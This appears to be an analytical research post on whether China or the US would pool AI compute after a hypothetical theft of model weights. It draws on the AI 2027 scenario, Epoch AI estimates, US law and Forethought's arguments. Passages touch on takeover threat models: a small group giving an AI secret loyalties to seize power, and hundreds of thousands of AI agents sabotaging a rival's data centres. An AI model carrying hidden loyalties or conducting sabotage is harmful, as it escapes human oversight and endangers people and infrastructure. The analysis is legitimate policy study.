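- Border rules that took effect on September 15 allow exit bans for people who break technology export laws in ways that endanger industrial or technological security, as described in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).
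- Later that month, officials extended the travel approvals to some researchers' and executives' spouses and children, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

These measures would make a merged laboratory easier to hold together, but they could reduce the number of future recruits. Bloomberg pointed out that people with global ambitions may now have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Researchers already abroad have a new reason not to return.

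Stolen weights would make recruitment harder still, because security officers would be wary of the many top researchers who have lived abroad. The officers would also want to divide the work so that few people knew where the model came from. That would undo much of the benefit of a merger, since researchers can't learn from one another's experiments if they aren't allowed to discuss them. A group small enough to be told everything would avoid this problem.

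Chinese AI leaders are cautious about their chances. Liu reports that at a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the probability of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at below 20%, and called even 20% "very optimistic". Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, said the gap might be widening.

Justin Lin was describing companies that compete as they do now, without stolen weights or a national pool. He thought part of the problem was that OpenAI and Anthropic could put enormous compute into next-generation research while Chinese companies were stretched thin. Pooling chips would ease that shortage, and stolen weights would narrow the gap for a while. But neither would supply the risk-takers Yao thinks China needs to lead rather than catch up, and putting all its best researchers under one management could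 leave it with even fewer.

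## Whether the victim would pool its compute in reply

Pooling would help China much less if the United States pooled its own chips in reply, because the United States has far more of them. But the US government would find it harder than China's to take chips from their owners, and in the *AI 2027* scenario it doesn't do so until nine months after the theft.

### How American compute is divided

Five American developers probably have the most compute. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their compute at the end of 2025 and lists the companies that own most of the chips.

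| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

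Together they had about 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. All the chips inside China were just enough to match OpenAI, but came to only 31% of the combined total.

Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The US government could therefore reach most American compute through five companies. Taking over Anthropic would give it a model and a staff but few chips.

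An American pool would also contain different kinds of chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's, Google designs its own, and Anthropic uses Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. If OpenAI got only 80% as much work from its rivals' chips as from its own, the pool would give it the equivalent of 3 times its present compute rather than 3.5 times.

### Concentration without a state order

American compute is already becoming more concentrated without any government order. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. At those rates, OpenAI's own share would rise from about 12.5% to 22% by the end of 2027, close to the 20% that Dean forecast for the leading developer. Epoch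 AI calls its projection naive because the leaders would eventually need more new chips than the industry could make.

Contracts can also move compute between rivals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with the capacity building up over May and June. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October. SpaceX rented out this compute even though it competes with Anthropic and its own AI laboratory could have used the chips.

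The market will probably leave several large developers rather than one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If a technology earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, its largest expense, while competing with OpenAI and Google. It had other expenses, but those figures don't suggest that it needs to merge.

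This kind of concentration is bad for the thief but not disastrous. It raises *L*, the leading developer's share of world compute in the parity formula, but leaves much of America's compute with the leader's rivals.

### What American pooling would do to the thief

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent in February 2027, and the other American companies together have five times as much as DeepCent. If OpenBrain got all of the other companies' compute, it would have seven times as much as DeepCent.

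Suppose the theft brings DeepCent exactly level with OpenBrain. The table uses Greenblatt's formula to estimate how long OpenBrain would then need to build a lead worth six months of progress at its pre-merger pace, assuming the merger moves only chips and takes effect immediately.

| OpenBrain's compute | Equal numbers of human researchers | Automated research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times DeepCent's (no merger) | 22 months | 12 months |
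| 5 times | 8 months | 3 months |
| 7 times | 6 months | 2 months |

If neither country had pooled its compute, OpenBrain would take nine months to pull ahead with human researchers, or six with automated ones. With five times DeepCent's compute, it would pull ahead sooner. So a thief that provokes the United States into pooling could end up worse off than if it had not pooled its own companies' compute.

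The real merger would take time to work. If reorganisation halved OpenBrain's pace for four months, its automated research would run no faster than DeepCent's, so its lead would stop growing but wouldn't shrink. Afterwards, with five times DeepCent's compute, it could make up the lost work in less than six weeks.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

American officials first discuss nationalising OpenBrain before the theft, when they see what Agent-2 can do. The president's advisers from the technology industry oppose it, and he settles for stricter security terms in the company's military contract. After the theft, he adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but does not pool the other American companies' chips.

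In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the White House has a contingency plan by August 2027 to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing companies. The White House would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of this plan in November, after OpenBrain has given up Agent-4 and DeepCent has almost caught up. Five rivals shut down their most advanced AI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

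| Share of world AI compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other American companies | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

America has 70% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain can use only 50 of those 70 percentage points. The other 20 are in small clusters, run critical services or would be too hard to secure. America therefore pools 71% of its compute, slightly less than the 75% China has pooled by August, and OpenBrain has five times China's compute rather than seven.

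The merger goes smoothly because the rival companies' leaders accept nominal payments for their chips and don't sue. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain, where they share power with government officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect severe legal and political problems if the chief executives resist, so the scenario shows the easiest version of an American merger.

### What American law allows

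The Defense Production Act is better suited to borrowing compute than to merging companies. It lets the president make a company accept national defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Officials might therefore order Amazon or Microsoft to give one developer's defence work priority at a data centre. The Act protects companies from lawsuits if complying makes them break other contracts. But Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so a forced sale of chips would need another legal basis.

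A company could ask a court to block the order. In April 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than eight weeks because Congress had not authorised it. A carefully written order under the Act would be easier to defend, but a judge could still freeze the transfer of chips while the case continued. An eight-week delay would equal OpenBrain's entire lead in August 2027.

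The government could also take over a developer by seizing its shares. Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the Constitution permits this if the owners receive just compensation. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but Porcaro thinks the government might pay far less. Shareholders would probably dispute the price.

Renting compute would be cheaper and more useful. OpenAI's four rivals had about 4.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Renting all of them at $2 an hour each, roughly what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, would cost about $77 billion a year. The price would be higher now because demand has pushed up rents, and the government might also have to compensate developers for lost business.

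Antitrust law would be a serious obstacle to a private merger of the leading developers, but a smaller one if the government wanted the merger. The Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement that officials have approved. Congress could also pass a new exemption.

Investors might be harder to satisfy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all own stakes in Anthropic, rent it chips, buy its products and compete with it, as Forlini explains. If Washington gave those chips to OpenAI, the three companies would still collect rent, but their Anthropic shares would lose value. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If it lost the chips but still had to pay for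 them, it would have a strong reason to sue.

A developer that would otherwise resist pooling might be glad for the government to take over its compute leases if its sales had collapsed and it could no longer afford them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute commitments remain.

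Relations between Washington and the developers were not good enough in 2026 to assume cooperation. In February the Department of War threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By October, Anthropic was warning investors that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

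The dispute shows that officials will threaten a leading developer and that a developer will fight back. But it concerned how the military could use one model, while an order to hand over compute would threaten a company's whole business. The US government has milder ways to gain influence. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies it had promised. A stake in an AI developer, or the power to approve models before release, would give officials some control without reallocating any chips.

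### For and against a single Western project

Aschenbrenner expected the American government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private start-ups couldn't protect superintelligence from foreign spies or be trusted to control it. Forethought disagrees that merging developers into one project is inevitable, since the government could work with several of them through defence contracts and security rules.

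The best argument for merging is that it could make AI development safer. Western companies would have less reason to neglect safety in order to beat one another. Fewer projects would also mean fewer chances for someone to build a dangerous system by mistake. And if pooled compute gave the United States a larger lead over China, it could slow down at the most dangerous point and still stay ahead. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has just lost its lead by slowing down, and the merger helps it recover.

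Forethought doubts that these benefits are as large as they look. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine rivals' models and publish safety research to look responsible. A single project might also be slower and less inventive. Pausing it might be especially hard for politicians who had created it to beat China.

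Forethought's main objection to a merger is that it would give too much power to too few people. Without competitors, the project would have little reason to sell its best models, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. A small group could more easily give the AI secret loyalties and use it to seize power. Officials could limit the project by law, such as by confining it to basic training and safety tests and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. But a project with enormous power might ignore those limits. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain.

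A theft followed by Chinese pooling would weaken some of these objections. Forethought fears that an American merger would prompt China to centralise and try harder to steal weights, but in this case China would already have done both. Forethought also accepts that merging would look better if China lacked the compute to keep up, which is roughly China's position at the end of 2026, judging by chip counts. The danger of a coup would remain, and might grow if officials could use the theft to silence critics.

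### Cheaper replies

Instead of pooling American companies' chips, Washington could protect the next model from theft, restrict China's supply of chips, or sabotage the Chinese project. These measures wouldn't speed up American research the way a merger would, but they are easier to start.

If research is automated and OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute, OpenBrain needs 12 months to build the six-month lead in the earlier table. Slowing DeepCent by 40% would shorten that time to about eight and a half months, and stopping DeepCent completely would shorten it to six. A merger that gave OpenBrain five times DeepCent's compute would shorten it to three. Measures against DeepCent can't shorten it to less than six months because they don't speed up OpenBrain.

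Better security might still matter most. A second theft would bring the thief level again, however much compute the victim had pooled. If the thief could steal a new model every few months, a faster American project would mainly give it better models to steal. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs the links between its sites for training and can't cut them, so it adds more monitoring and another layer of encryption.

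Security measures also have drawbacks. OpenBrain requires clearances for everyone working on its models, and sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people sympathetic to AI safety. This does little harm to its research because AI does most of the work by then. Losing those people would do more harm to a real company in late 2026.

Chip restrictions work slowly on a pool that already exists. If China could otherwise add as many chips from Huawei and smugglers in 2027 as in 2026, ending all smuggling would leave it with only about 10% less compute after a year than it would otherwise have. The November 2026 rule on remote access could work faster, because it affects chips that Chinese companies are already renting. In *AI 2027*, Washington also requires hardware that reveals a chip's location, which would help it find smuggled chips but wouldn't disable chips without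 that hardware.

### A pooled site as a target

Pooling chips at one site makes them easier to protect from hackers but also easier to find. China's Centralized Development Zone has four-fifths of DeepCent's compute by August 2027. The site uses 4 gigawatts of power, so it would be hard to hide from satellites, and one successful attack on its power supply could stop most of the project.

Cutting the zone off from outside networks protects it from the first American cyberattacks, but by December 2027 attacks and the fear of them are slowing DeepCent by about 25%. The company must repeatedly check its training data for sabotage, and having so much in one place makes it more cautious. OpenBrain is also attacked but slows less because it has more compute and is less worried about a single point of failure.

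American attacks become more effective as the models improve. In February 2028 OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI agents looking for ways to disrupt the zone. The best targets are outside the zone's computer network: the supply of new chips, the power lines and the few people who work in the zone. By then the attacks are slowing DeepCent by 40%. That figure is a guess, but the choice of targets makes sense, because a data centre that disconnects from the internet still needs electricity and deliveries.

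Washington also asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres physically. Such an attack would risk a war between nuclear powers, and the zone is next to a nuclear power station. If Beijing left its chips in many cities instead, an attacker would have to hit many more targets. But each site would need its own guards and security staff, and the links between sites would give hackers more places to get in.

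The US would face a similar choice if it pooled its compute. Forethought expects one government-backed project to have better security than several private ones, but warns that it would attract more serious attacks and could be harder to defend because of its size. If OpenBrain began using its rivals' data centres before securing them, the merger could make the next theft easier.

### Who moves first after a theft

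Beijing can probably take over working data centres faster than Washington can, because the companies that own them have little hope of stopping it in court. Building a new site is much slower, because the site fills only as new chips arrive, so China's head start on pooling in *AI 2027* matters a good deal.

American companies can transfer compute quickly. In its first deal with SpaceX, Anthropic rented a data centre equal to 16% of all the compute inside China at the end of 2025, with about two months allowed for the capacity to build up. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could also move those chips to another customer fairly quickly. Larger transfers would be harder because most chips already serve customers who depend on them.

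Under the same simple assumptions, an earlier merger would give OpenBrain a much larger lead. Without a merger, a year of automated research after the theft would give it a lead equal to six months of progress at its original pace. That lead would be 10.5 months if a merger took effect nine months after the theft, and 24 months if it took effect immediately.

Detecting the theft makes a fast reply possible but doesn't guarantee one. In *AI 2027*, an AI monitor notices the theft the same morning, yet Washington doesn't merge the companies until OpenBrain has lost its lead. An undetected theft would delay even less drastic replies, because American officials might attribute a sudden improvement in Chinese models to better research or distillation.

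A government that detected the theft would also have to decide whether to reveal that it knew. It could improve security quietly, but an order for five large cloud companies to pool their compute would probably leak and warn Beijing to protect its own pool. A thief that wanted American compute to stay divided among companies would also do better to pool its chips quietly and release unremarkable models than to show Washington how close it was to catching up.
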